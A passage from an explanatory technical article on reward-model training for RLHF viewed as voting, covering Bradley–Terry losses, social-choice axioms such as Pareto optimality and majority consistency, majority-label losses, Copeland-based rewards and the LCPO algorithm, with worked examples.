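# Preference-learning losses and rules built to satisfy Pareto optimality and majority consistency

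## Reward learning as voting, and the axioms at stake

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's responses, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers train reward models on people's judgments, then use the scores to train a language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Annotators often disagree, and training combines their choices into one score per response, much as an election combines ballots into one result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, provides axioms for judging such methods. In 2024, researchers proved that the standard way of training a reward model can violate two of the least demanding axioms. The trained model can even score a response below another that every annotator thought worse. Several losses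 and voting rules now satisfy one or both axioms, but each requires more computation or annotation, or gives up other properties.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x) for the reward of response x. The model gives the probability that an annotator prefers x to y as

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

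Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward option has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities. To find the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which sums ln(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))) over every comparison in the data.

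Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer x to y, and the data contain no other comparisons. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the vote share, which happens at a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Widening the gap would lower the loss on the majority's choices but raise the loss on the minority's choices by more.

If annotators are all measuring one shared quantity with some noise, the dissenting third made mistakes and the fitted score is an estimate of the truth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that this reading fails where people hold different values, because fitting a score then settles a conflict instead of averaging out errors. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different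 labels on 50.1% of the items. Some of that must be noise, but on the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Two matching labels are weak evidence of a settled view, so this figure doesn't prove a clash of values, but it does make it harder to believe that everyone is measuring the same thing.

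When people really disagree, someone has to choose how to resolve the disagreement, and that choice can determine which alternative wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Borda count, which gives an alternative one point for each rival that a voter places below it, yields the ranking C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places and recounts, yields A, B, C. Ranked pairs yields B, C, A. Bradley–Terry training is also a voting rule, though few people who use it think of it as one. With unrestricted rewards, it ranks responses as Borda count does.

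Every voting rule has drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, if a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and orders each pair of options using only voters' rankings of that pair, then a single voter dictates the result. Social choice theorists therefore compare rules by which axioms they satisfy.

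Some developers judge responses against written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle as a voter. They consider unanimity more relevant in this setting because two responses often rank the same way under all three principles, while a large group of annotators rarely agrees. Violating Pareto optimality then means giving a higher reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another.

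### Linear rewards and the rankings they allow

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, introduced the setting in which most of this work takes place, which they call linear social choice. A candidate is a prompt together with a response. Each candidate x has a fixed list of k numbers, its feature vector φ(x). A linear reward multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results:

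r(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩,

where θ is the vector of weights. Training can change θ and nothing else. Each voter submits a ranking of the candidates, and all the voters' rankings together make up the profile. A rule takes the profile and must return a feasible ranking, meaning a strict ranking that some θ produces.

Ge and colleagues also assume that every voter's own ranking is feasible. This guarantees that at least one feasible ranking respects every unanimous preference, because any single voter's ranking does.

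The linear model corresponds to one way of building reward models, in which the engineer freezes a trained language model, uses the numbers in its last hidden layer as features, and trains only a small linear layer on top. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 features, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a linear reward on frozen features from Gemma 2. Many developers train the features along with the final layer, so Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a special case that is convenient to analyse. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the trouble persists for some richer reward models.

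Fixed features limit which rankings are feasible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which three candidates have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so only two of the six rankings are feasible.

More features allow more rankings. With k features and at most k + 1 candidates in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), every ranking is feasible. A linear layer on 2,048 features could therefore put 2,049 such candidates in any order, but a training set with tens of thousands of responses has far more candidates than that. The number of feasible rankings of m candidates is at most about m raised to a multiple of k, which grows much more slowly than m factorial, the number of all rankings.

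Because of these limits, a linear reward may be unable to rank first a candidate that beats every other by majority vote. Ge and colleagues place six candidates one unit from the origin, in both directions along three axes, and a seventh at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The seventh lies inside the solid whose corners are the other six. A linear reward is always largest at a corner, so no θ can rank the seventh first. Yet three voters with feasible rankings can each put a different corner first and the seventh candidate second. The seventh then beats every other candidate by at least two votes to one.

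### Testing a set of demands

Whether a linear reward can meet a given list of pairwise demands is easy to check by computer. For every demand that x rank above y, write the inequality

⟨θ, φ(x) − φ(y)⟩ ≥ 1,

and look for a θ that satisfies all of them. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The 1 on the right-hand side is arbitrary. If some θ puts every pair in the right order, multiplying θ by a large enough number makes every reward gap at least 1, so the program misses nothing. It also excludes θ = 0, which would leave all candidates tied. To test a complete ranking, it is enough to list the demands between neighbours.

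No θ ranks the middle candidate first on the line with features 0, 1 and 2. Ranking it above the candidate at 0 requires θ ≥ 1, and ranking it above the candidate at 2 requires −θ ≥ 1. These constraints contradict each other, so the program reports that they are infeasible.

### The axioms

Ge and colleagues adapted most of the following axioms from classical voting theory to linear rewards; Nasipuri and colleagues added Condorcet consistency.

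| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality (PO) | If every voter prefers x to y, the output ranks x above y. | All five annotators prefer a correct proof to a flawed one, so the correct proof must score higher. |
| Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) | If one feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the output is that ranking. | Three voters rank x, y, z; x, z, y; and y, x, z. Majorities favour x over y, y over z and x over z, so the output must be x, y, z if a linear reward can produce it. |
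| Condorcet consistency | A candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate (a Condorcet winner) comes first. | Three voters rank x, y, z; z, y, x; and y, x, z. Candidate y beats each rival two to one and must come first. |
| Majority consistency | A candidate that more than half the voters place first comes first. | Three of five voters place x first and the other two place it last; x must still come first. |
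| Winner monotonicity | Raising the winning candidate in a voter's ranking never makes it lose first place. | x wins, and then one voter moves x from third to second; x must still win. |
| Separability | If two groups of voters yield the same ranking separately, they yield it when pooled. | Last month's annotators yield x, y, z and so do this month's; the combined data must yield x, y, z. |

Any Condorcet consistent rule is also majority consistent, because a candidate that most voters place first beats every rival by majority. A majority consistent rule need not be Condorcet consistent, because a candidate can beat every rival without being most voters' first choice. In the table's Condorcet example, only one voter in three places y first. PMC is stronger than majority consistency in that it fixes the whole ranking, but it often imposes no requirement. Majorities can form a cycle, as they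 do among the 23 voters above, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The majority ranking may also exist but be infeasible, as with the seven candidates around the origin. PO applies in all these cases.

PO is the least controversial of these axioms. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity among many people is rare, but they defend PO as a minimum requirement because every standard voting rule in the classical setting satisfies it, and a rule that violates it ignores the strongest agreement voters can express.

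A C1 rule uses only which candidate in each pair the majority prefers, so it treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates it beats by majority. In the table's PMC example, x has a score of 2, y has 1 and z has 0.

### The general loss and the failure theorem

Bradley–Terry training belongs to a larger family. Let n(x over y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y, and let ℓ be any loss function. The total loss is

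L(θ) = sum over ordered pairs (x, y) of n(x over y) · ℓ(r(y) − r(x)).

The input z to ℓ is negative when the reward agrees with the voters being counted and positive when it disagrees. Choosing ℓ(z) = ln(1 + exp(z)) gives the Bradley–Terry loss. Other common choices are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + z), and the exponential loss, exp(z). All three are convex, meaning their slope never decreases as z grows. Engineers like convex losses because, with a linear reward, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

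Ge and colleagues proved that minimising L violates both PO and PMC for some candidates and voters with feasible rankings, whenever the loss ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0) and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. The condition on ℓ(0) only excludes degenerate cases in which θ = 0 is optimal and all candidates tie. Sometimes no θ attains the infimum of L, and L only approaches it as θ grows. The rule may then output any ranking whose parameter vectors bring L arbitrarily close to the infimum.

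Missing data cannot explain the result. In the proof every voter ranks every candidate, and every pair receives the same number of comparisons.

### A worked example with six candidates

The proof's construction, applied here to the Bradley–Terry loss, starts with three candidates that have two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c and one third rank them c, b, a.

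Each pair therefore splits two to one, and each pair taken alone would call for a reward gap of 0.69. The three gaps cannot all be 0.69, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The loss is smallest at a compromise. By symmetry the gap from a to b equals the gap from b to c; call it g. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

σ(g) + σ(2g) = 4/3, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

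and the solution is g ≈ 0.47. The gap from a to b is the first weight, θ₁, since a − b = (1, 0). The gap from b to c is θ₁ + θ₂. Both equal 0.47, so the optimal θ is about (0.47, 0). The second feature gets no weight at all.

Now add a slightly shifted copy of each candidate:

- a' = a + (−e, 0)
- b' = b + (−e, 0)
- c' = c + (−e, de)

Here e is a small positive number and d lies between 0 and 1. Two thirds of the voters rank the six candidates a, a', b, b', c', c. The other third rank them c', c, b', b, a', a. Both groups prefer c' to c, but they disagree about every other pair.

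When e = 0, each copy coincides with its original. Every comparison among the three originals then appears four times, and the comparisons between a candidate and its own copy add only a constant to the loss, so the best θ is still (0.47, 0). By continuity, the best θ for small positive e is close to that. The reward of c' minus the reward of c is e(−θ₁ + dθ₂), which is about −0.47e, so c' scores below c even though every voter prefers c'.

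| Candidate | Features | Reward at θ = (0.47, 0) | Reward at θ = (1, 2/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.94 | 2 + 2/d |
| a' | (2 − e, 1) | 0.94 − 0.47e | 2 + 2/d − e |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.47 | 1 + 2/d |
| b' | (1 − e, 1) | 0.47 − 0.47e | 1 + 2/d − e |
| c' | (−e, de) | −0.47e | e |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that a linear reward could have done better. The vector (1, 2/d) produces the majority's ranking, so that ranking is feasible and PMC requires it. The learned ranking a, a', b, b', c, c' differs from it only on the one pair that everyone ranks the same way. The minority's ranking is also feasible, since the vector (−1, 0) produces it.

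The published proof mistakenly gives (1, 1) as the majority's vector here, which assigns c' a reward of −(1 − d)e, lower than c's. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect parameter vector and that the theorem holds once the vector is corrected. Replacing (1, 1) with (1, 2/d) fixes the proof.

The same result holds for any majority share strictly between one half and one, not only the two-to-one split. The Bradley–Terry optimum for the three originals still has a positive first weight and a zero second weight, and c' still ranks below c once e is small enough.

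When d = 1/2, c' scores at least as high as c only if θ₂ is at least twice θ₁. The lowest-loss vector that meets this condition is about (0.22, 0.43), and it raises the loss per voter on the three original pairs from 1.927 to 1.939. The copies multiply the increase by four, to roughly 0.05. The comparison between c' and c can offset only about 0.23e of this increase, or 0.002 when e is 0.01. Minimizing the loss misranks the unanimous pair because the two candidates have nearly the same features, so the error adds almost nothing to the loss.

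That is also a reason not to overstate the example. The reversed reward gap is tiny, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. But Halpern and colleagues caution that when developers train the language model hard to maximize the reward, even a small gap can move a lot of probability from one response to another.

Hollender and Kraiczy trace the failure to the disputed comparisons. Each one contributes a loss term in both directions, so a large reward gap raises the loss whichever candidate it favours. Together these terms limit the length of θ, and comparisons between candidates with very different features have the most influence on how that length is divided among θ's components. Without the dissenting third of voters, this limit would disappear. Every remaining voter would agree with the vector (1, 2/d), and multiplying it by ever larger numbers would push the loss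 towards zero while always ranking c' above c.

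## Training on majority labels

In the six-candidate example, the ordinary loss misranks c' and c because a third of the voters dissent on every other pair, and their votes make large reward gaps costly. One remedy is to count the votes on each pair before training and keep only the result. If 60 annotators prefer x to y and 40 prefer y to x, the training set then holds a single comparison, with x as the winner. Ge and colleagues analysed the loss that results:

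L_maj(θ) = sum over ordered pairs (x, y) in which a majority prefers x to y of ℓ(r(y) − r(x)).

This majority-label loss differs from the general loss only in its weights. The vote count n(x over y) becomes 1 if x has a majority over y and 0 if it doesn't, and exactly tied pairs drop out. Minimising the loss is therefore a C1 rule, as long as ties between equally good rankings always break the same way.

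### Why the majority ranking wins

Ge and colleagues proved that the majority-label loss satisfies PMC for linear rewards. The loss function ℓ must be nondecreasing and take some value below ℓ(0), but it need not be convex.

Suppose that a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and let θ be a vector that produces it. Then r(y) − r(x), the input to ℓ, is negative whenever a majority prefers x to y. Multiplying θ by a larger and larger number makes all these inputs more negative in proportion, which moves every term of the loss towards the lowest value that ℓ can approach. For the Bradley–Terry loss that value is 0, so the total loss can be made arbitrarily close to 0.

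Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong. On that pair, the majority's choice has a reward no higher than its rival's, so that pair's loss term is at least ℓ(0), which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for the Bradley–Terry loss. A wrong ranking therefore has a loss of at least ℓ(0) whatever the weights. The rule must output the right ranking because its loss can be lower than ℓ(0).

In the six-candidate example, the vector (1, 2/d) produces the majority's ranking. With d = 1/2 and e = 0.01, this vector is (1, 4), and it gives a reward gap of only 0.01 on each of the three pairs of near-copies and at least 0.99 on each of the other twelve. Its total loss is about 3.3, far above the floor. The loss falls below 0.69 when the vector is scaled up to about (135, 540), and is roughly 0.0001 at (1000, 4000). For comparison, the minimiser of the ordinary loss was (0.47, 0).

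### How long gradient descent takes

In practice, training starts near zero and follows the gradient. When the majority ranking is feasible, no finite θ minimizes the majority-label loss. The data are then separable, meaning that some vector gets every comparison right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a small fixed step size, the loss on such data after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t, while the length of θ grows only like ln t. The direction of θ converges to the one that makes the smallest reward gap as large as possible among vectors of equal length. In the six-candidate example, that direction is (1, 2/d).

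The direction converges very slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/ln t for almost all data sets. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can converge to a different direction, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that loss functions with heavier tails than the logistic loss can also change the direction. This matters less for PMC, because every direction that separates the data produces the majority ranking. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple stopping test, which is that every comparison is in the right order once the average loss over n comparisons is below ℓ(0)/n. The test uses the same floor argument as the PMC proof, with the total loss divided by n.

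Even so, near-copies can delay the right ranking for a long time. Suppose we run gradient descent on the summed Bradley–Terry loss in the six-candidate example with d = 1/2 and e = 0.01, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1. The twelve pairs with large feature differences dominate the early steps and push θ roughly towards (2, 1), which puts c' below c. Once θ ranks those pairs correctly by a wide margin, most of the remaining gradient comes from the three pairs of near-copies, and it is tiny. Two of these three pairs increase the first weight, but c' ranks above c only when the second weight is more than twice the first. That happens when θ reaches about (96, 192), after roughly 700,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, the model still reverses the same unanimous pair as under the ordinary loss.

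Larger steps can help gradient descent find a separating vector sooner. Zhang and colleagues proved that it finds one within 1/γ² steps if the step size is large and grows as the loss shrinks. Here γ is the smallest reward gap under the best vector of length 1, with the features scaled so that no difference between two compared candidates is longer than 1. The perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, has the same guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also constructed data sets on which any method that combines only past gradients needs a number of steps proportional to 1/γ², if there are enough comparisons. In this case γ is about 0.0011, so the guarantee is about 855,000 steps, which is no fewer than plain gradient descent needed.

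*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026), the newest result in this line, shows that with a constant but very large step size, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), where earlier bounds grew like 1/√ε. With two features, as here, the bound doesn't depend on ε. But it includes a factor of 1/γ⁴, and for the six candidates it comes to more than 10¹⁷ steps. Bounds of this type are weakest for data with near-copies, which are the data that caused the PO violation. Gong and Li also note that on data that aren't separable, large steps can make gradient descent cycle instead of converging. An engineer who hasn't checked whether the majority ranking is feasible doesn't know whether the data are separable.

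The linear program from the previous section avoids these problems when its constraints are the majority's choices. But if no vector satisfies every constraint, the program produces no ranking, whereas the majority-label loss still yields a compromise.

### What a limit on the weights does

Engineers often limit the size of weights, for instance by penalizing their squared size, because large weights can fit noise in the training data. The PMC proof fails under any such limit, since it requires scaling θ up without bound.

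Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with a single voter. The voter's vector is v = (e, 1), where e now stands for any number between 0 and 1, and there are three candidates:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0, 0)
- c = (−t, t), where t is a tiny positive number

The voter's own rewards are e for a, t(1 − e) for c and 0 for b, so for small t the voter ranks them a, c, b. Now require θ to have length 1. The three Bradley–Terry terms are

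- a over b: ln(1 + exp(−θ₁))
- a over c: ln(1 + exp(−(1 + t)θ₁ + tθ₂))
- c over b: ln(1 + exp(−t(θ₂ − θ₁)))

As t shrinks, the a-over-c term approaches the a-over-b term, and the c-over-b term approaches ln 2 whatever θ is. The total approaches 2 ln(1 + exp(−θ₁)) + ln 2, which only (1, 0) minimises among vectors of length 1. For small enough t, the best vector is therefore close to (1, 0). Since c ranks above b only if θ₂ exceeds θ₁, the learned ranking is a, b, c.

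With one voter, the majority's label on each pair is that voter's label, so the majority-label loss equals the ordinary loss. Both violate PO and PMC under the limit, even though there is no disagreement. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget. The two comparisons that involve a have long difference vectors, so using the budget on θ₁ lowers the loss more than using it on the short difference between c and b.

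Loosening the limit on the vector's length helps, but no fixed limit is loose enough for every set of candidates. When t = 0.01, the best vector ranks c above b once the permitted length exceeds about 7.5. Each tenfold reduction in t raises the required length by about 3.3. A penalty on squared weights behaves similarly. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that the minimiser's direction approaches the one that maximises the smallest gap as the penalty shrinks to zero, but generally not when the penalty is fixed. So the more alike two candidates are, the weaker the penalty has to be, and the less it does to prevent overfitting.

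### Why majorities alone cannot secure PO

If the majority ranking is feasible, the majority-label loss (without a limit on the weights) also respects every unanimous preference, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Violations of PO can therefore arise only where PMC imposes no requirement. Ge and colleagues proved that they do arise there and that a better loss function would not prevent them, because every C1 rule that must return a linear reward violates PO for some profile.

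The proof uses nine candidates with four features each. Four candidates, p1 to p4, lie one unit from the origin along the four axes, so p2 is at (0, 1, 0, 0). Four more, q1 to q4, lie at the opposite points, so q2 is at (0, −1, 0, 0). The ninth, f, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

Five voters produce these majorities:

- f beats every other candidate.
- Each p beats each q.
- p1 beats p2 and p3, p2 beats p3 and p4, p3 beats p4, and p4 beats p1.
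- Among the q's, every one of these results is reversed, so q2 beats q1, and so on.

Like the seventh candidate in the previous section's example, f lies inside the solid whose corners are the other candidates, so every linear reward ranks at least one of them above f.

A C1 rule returns the same ranking for every profile that has these majorities. Ge and colleagues show that for any candidate the rule places above f, there is a profile with these majorities in which all five voters prefer f to that candidate. In every profile, each voter ranks one of the p's first, f second, then the other three p's, and then the q's in the reverse of the order they gave the p's. In the table, "2134" stands for the ranking p2, f, p1, p3, p4, q4, q3, q1, q2.

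| Candidate placed above f | Rankings of the five voters |
|---|---|
| p1 | 2134; 3124; 3241; 4123 (two voters) |
| p2 | 1234 (two voters); 3241 (two voters); 4123 |
| p3 | 1234 (two voters); 2341 (two voters); 4123 |
| p4 | 1234 (two voters); 2413 (two voters); 3412 |
| any q | any of the profiles above |

In the row for p1, the voters' first choices are p2, p3, p3, p4 and p4. Nobody ranks p1 first and everybody ranks f second, so all five prefer f to p1. The majorities are still the required ones. The voter with 3124 and the two with 4123 rank p1 above p2, so p1 beats p2. The voter with 3241 and the two with 4123 rank p4 above p1, so p4 beats p1. Every ranking in the table is feasible, because a large first weight and small, decreasing weights on the other axes produce it.

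Ge and colleagues say that the majority ranking in their example exists but is infeasible. This is slightly inaccurate, because p1, p2, p3 and p4 form a cycle, so there is no majority ranking. The argument requires only a Condorcet winner that no linear reward can rank first.

A C1 rule cannot distinguish unanimous majorities from other majorities. For example, f beats p1 by five votes to none in the row for p1, but by only three to two in the row for p2. A rule that also uses information about which preferences are unanimous can satisfy PO with linear rewards, and Ge and colleagues constructed one by adding this information to a version of Copeland's rule.

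The theorem is surprising given classical voting theory, where C1 rules such as ranking candidates by Copeland score easily satisfy PO. In the nine-candidate profile, the Copeland ranking puts f first with eight wins, and only the restriction to linear rewards prevents f from being ranked first.

### Free rewards follow Copeland scores

The majority-label loss behaves much better without that restriction. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) study the Bradley–Terry version of this loss when training can set each response's reward independently. They call the method Copeland RLHF because the learned rewards rank responses by Copeland score.

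To see why, consider a small increase in r(x), with σ defined as in the six-candidate example. For each y that x beats, the loss contains the term −ln σ(r(x) − r(y)), whose slope is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − 1. For each y that beats x, the corresponding slope is σ(r(x) − r(y)). Adding them up gives the sum of all the σ terms minus the number of wins. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

wins(x) = sum over all other responses y of σ(r(x) − r(y)).

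The left side is x's Copeland score. The right side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts if x meets each rival once. The same equation is familiar from rating sports teams. Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted strengths make each team's expected wins equal its actual wins.

If r(x) is greater than r(y), the model gives x a better chance than y of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating y. The predicted total of wins is therefore higher for x. At the minimum of the loss, predicted and actual totals are equal, so x also has the higher Copeland score. If the two rewards are equal, the same comparison shows that the scores are equal. The rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as their Copeland scores.

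This argument holds only if every pair counts equally. If some pairs were never compared, or if tied pairs are dropped, responses are compared against different sets of alternatives and the term-by-term comparison no longer works. Xiao and colleagues assume an odd number of voters or some way of breaking ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each response would also work.

The ordinary loss satisfies the same equation, except that a response's vote share against each rival replaces its win or loss. The left side becomes the sum of those shares, which is the Borda count divided by the number of voters. This explains the Borda order mentioned in the previous section. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that result for standard preference learning.

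The two losses can disagree even about which response is best. Suppose three voters rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and two voters rank them b, c, a. Response a beats both b and c three to two, and b beats c five to zero.

| Response | Majority wins | Borda points | Reward, ordinary loss | Reward, majority labels with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 6 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
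| b | 1 | 7 | 1.55 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.76 |

(Only differences matter under the ordinary loss, so c's reward there is set to 0. The penalty is explained below.)

The ordinary loss ranks b first, although three of the five voters put a first. This one profile shows that the loss violates majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and PMC. The majority-label loss produces the ranking a, b, c. It is debatable whether that ranking is better, since nobody ranks b last and two voters rank a last.

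Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude from the Borda result that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Here the three voters who prefer a could claim to rank the responses a, c, b. Response a would then win with 6 Borda points, against 5 for c and 4 for b. Under majority labels these voters need not lie, because a already wins. In other profiles, voters can manipulate Copeland's rule too.

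### When the rewards have no finite minimum

The derivation above assumed that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, but with majority labels it often doesn't. Butler and Whelan restate Lester Ford's 1957 result that finite Bradley–Terry estimates exist if and only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner of each game to the loser. You must be able to get from any competitor to any other by following the arrows.

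Ordinary data usually meet this condition because most pairs have some votes each way. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses votes each way, together with a chain of comparisons connecting all the competitors, as a sufficient condition. Majority labels never meet this sufficient condition because they leave each pair with one winner and no votes the other way. A finite minimum can then exist only if majority wins lead in a cycle through all the responses.

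With three responses, that leaves only the case in which each wins once, and all three rewards come out equal. With four or more, the result can be more informative. Take p1 to p4 from the nine-candidate example as four responses with free rewards. Their Copeland scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and they form a cycle, so a finite minimum exists. The equation for p1 becomes

σ(0) + 2σ(g) = 2,

where g is the reward gap between the upper and the lower two. Hence σ(g) = 3/4 and g = ln 3, or about 1.10. Responses p1 and p2 receive the same reward even though p1 beats p2, and p4 ranks below p1 even though it beats p1. Copeland scores count wins and ignore whom they were against.

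If there is a Condorcet winner, the loss has no finite minimum, because that response wins every comparison and raising its reward always lowers the loss. The same is true whenever a majority ranking exists, since its top response is a Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues assume a finite minimum in their derivation, but there is none in any case where PMC or Condorcet consistency imposes a requirement.

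One of two ways to fill the gap follows from Butler and Whelan's treatment of sports results. They put two teams in the same group if a chain of wins leads from each to the other, assign probability 1 to a win by a higher group over a lower one, and estimate strengths within each group from the games between its members. Applied to majority labels, this method gives the ranking that the loss approaches as the rewards grow without limit. All responses in a group beat the same number of outsiders, so ordering them by wins inside the group matches ordering them by Copeland score. Every member of a higher group has a higher Copeland score than every member of a lower one. The limit therefore preserves the Copeland order, with ties where scores are equal.

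The other way is to add a penalty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do for the ordinary loss. Add (λ/2) times the sum of squared rewards, with λ greater than 0. The loss then has exactly one minimiser, and the equation there becomes

wins(x) = λ r(x) + sum over all other responses y of σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The extra term also increases with r(x), so the earlier argument still applies, and x has more wins than y whenever r(x) is greater than r(y). The order is exactly the Copeland order for any positive λ. The last column of the table uses this penalty with λ = 0.1. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises a's reward from 1.76 to 3.39 and lowers c's to −3.39, but the order stays the same. The votes determine only the order, so the size of the gaps now depends on the engineer's choice of λ.

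A penalty is harmless here, unlike the limit on the weights that caused a reversal in the one-voter example, because the rewards are free. If the rewards in that example were free, raising the reward of c would leave those of a and b unchanged, and the penalty would apply equally to all three. With linear rewards, ranking c above b means changing weights that also determine the much larger gaps between a and the other two, so a penalty on those weights favours comparisons with large feature differences over the rest.

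### Why the two results on PO are compatible

Xiao and colleagues prove that Copeland RLHF satisfies PO, majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and PMC when every voter ranks all the responses. This seems to contradict the theorem that every C1 rule with linear output violates PO, since both results apply to minimisers of the majority-label loss.

To prove PO, suppose every voter prefers x to y. Any majority that prefers y to a third response z also prefers x to z, so x beats every third response that y beats. Since x also beats y, it has at least one more win than y and a strictly higher reward. The published proof omits x's win over y and concludes only that y never ranks above x, which would allow a tie. The other axioms follow from counting wins. With m responses, a Condorcet winner has m − 1 wins and every other response has at most m − 2. If a majority ranking exists, the Copeland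 scores from top to bottom are m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0.

The proof relies on each voter having transitive preferences. An annotator who labels isolated pairs can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. If those are the only labels, all three rewards are equal, even though every vote on x and y favours x. Xiao and colleagues therefore exclude such data from their PO result. They also point out that the majority-label loss is the same as the ordinary loss when each pair has only one label.

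All of this uses the equation between actual and predicted wins for each response separately. A linear reward doesn't satisfy that equation in general. Changing one weight changes many rewards at once, so setting the slope of the loss to zero gives only

sum over x of (wins(x) − predicted wins(x)) · φ(x) = 0.

With k features, this gives k equations for m candidates. One candidate can have more wins than the model predicts and another fewer, as long as the errors cancel when weighted by the features. The nine-candidate example has four equations, and the errors have to be large enough to keep f out of first place despite its eight wins. Copeland RLHF would rank f first, followed by p1 and p2 with six wins each, and would violate no unanimous preference.

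The difference disappears with at most k + 1 candidates in general position, because the errors can then cancel only if each is zero. Linear rewards therefore follow the Copeland order too. Hollender and Kraiczy similarly observe that, under the ordinary loss with complete data, two features and three candidates that don't lie on a line, any finite minimiser satisfies PO.

Xiao and colleagues present their theorem as a simpler alternative to the Copeland-based rule of Ge and colleagues. It is simpler, but it solves an easier problem. It lets the reward take any value on each training response, so the rewards imply nothing about new responses, which a reward model is mainly used to score. Ge and colleagues restrict the reward to a function of features so that it generalises, and that restriction creates the conflict with PO. A neural network trained in full lies between the two settings. If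 it is flexible enough to give every training response whatever reward minimises the penalised loss, and the data include a majority label for every pair, it will rank those responses by Copeland score. Neither theorem covers how it will rank new responses.

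## Leximax Copeland: filling the ranking place by place

Ge and colleagues built leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO) by requiring a version of Copeland's rule to respect unanimous preferences. LCPO fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference.

### The algorithm

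LCPO takes the candidates' feature vectors, the majority's choice on each pair, and the unanimous pairs. It doesn't need anyone's full ranking.

1. Compute every candidate's Copeland score and fix an order for breaking ties.
2. For the highest open place, go through the candidates that have no place yet, starting with the highest score.
3. Test each such candidate x with a linear program. Look for a θ that gives a reward gap of at least 1, in the right direction, on every unanimous pair, between each placed candidate and the next, between the last placed candidate and x, and between x and every other candidate without a place.
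4. Give the place to the first candidate that passes, and return to step 2 until every place is full.
5. Return the ranking, together with the θ from the last successful test, which produces it.

Some candidate always passes the test for each place, provided that at least one θ satisfies all the unanimous pairs. That θ produces a full ranking (after a slight nudge if it leaves candidates tied), and the candidate at the top can take first place. The candidate ranked second by the θ from the successful first-place test can then take second place, and the same argument covers each later place.

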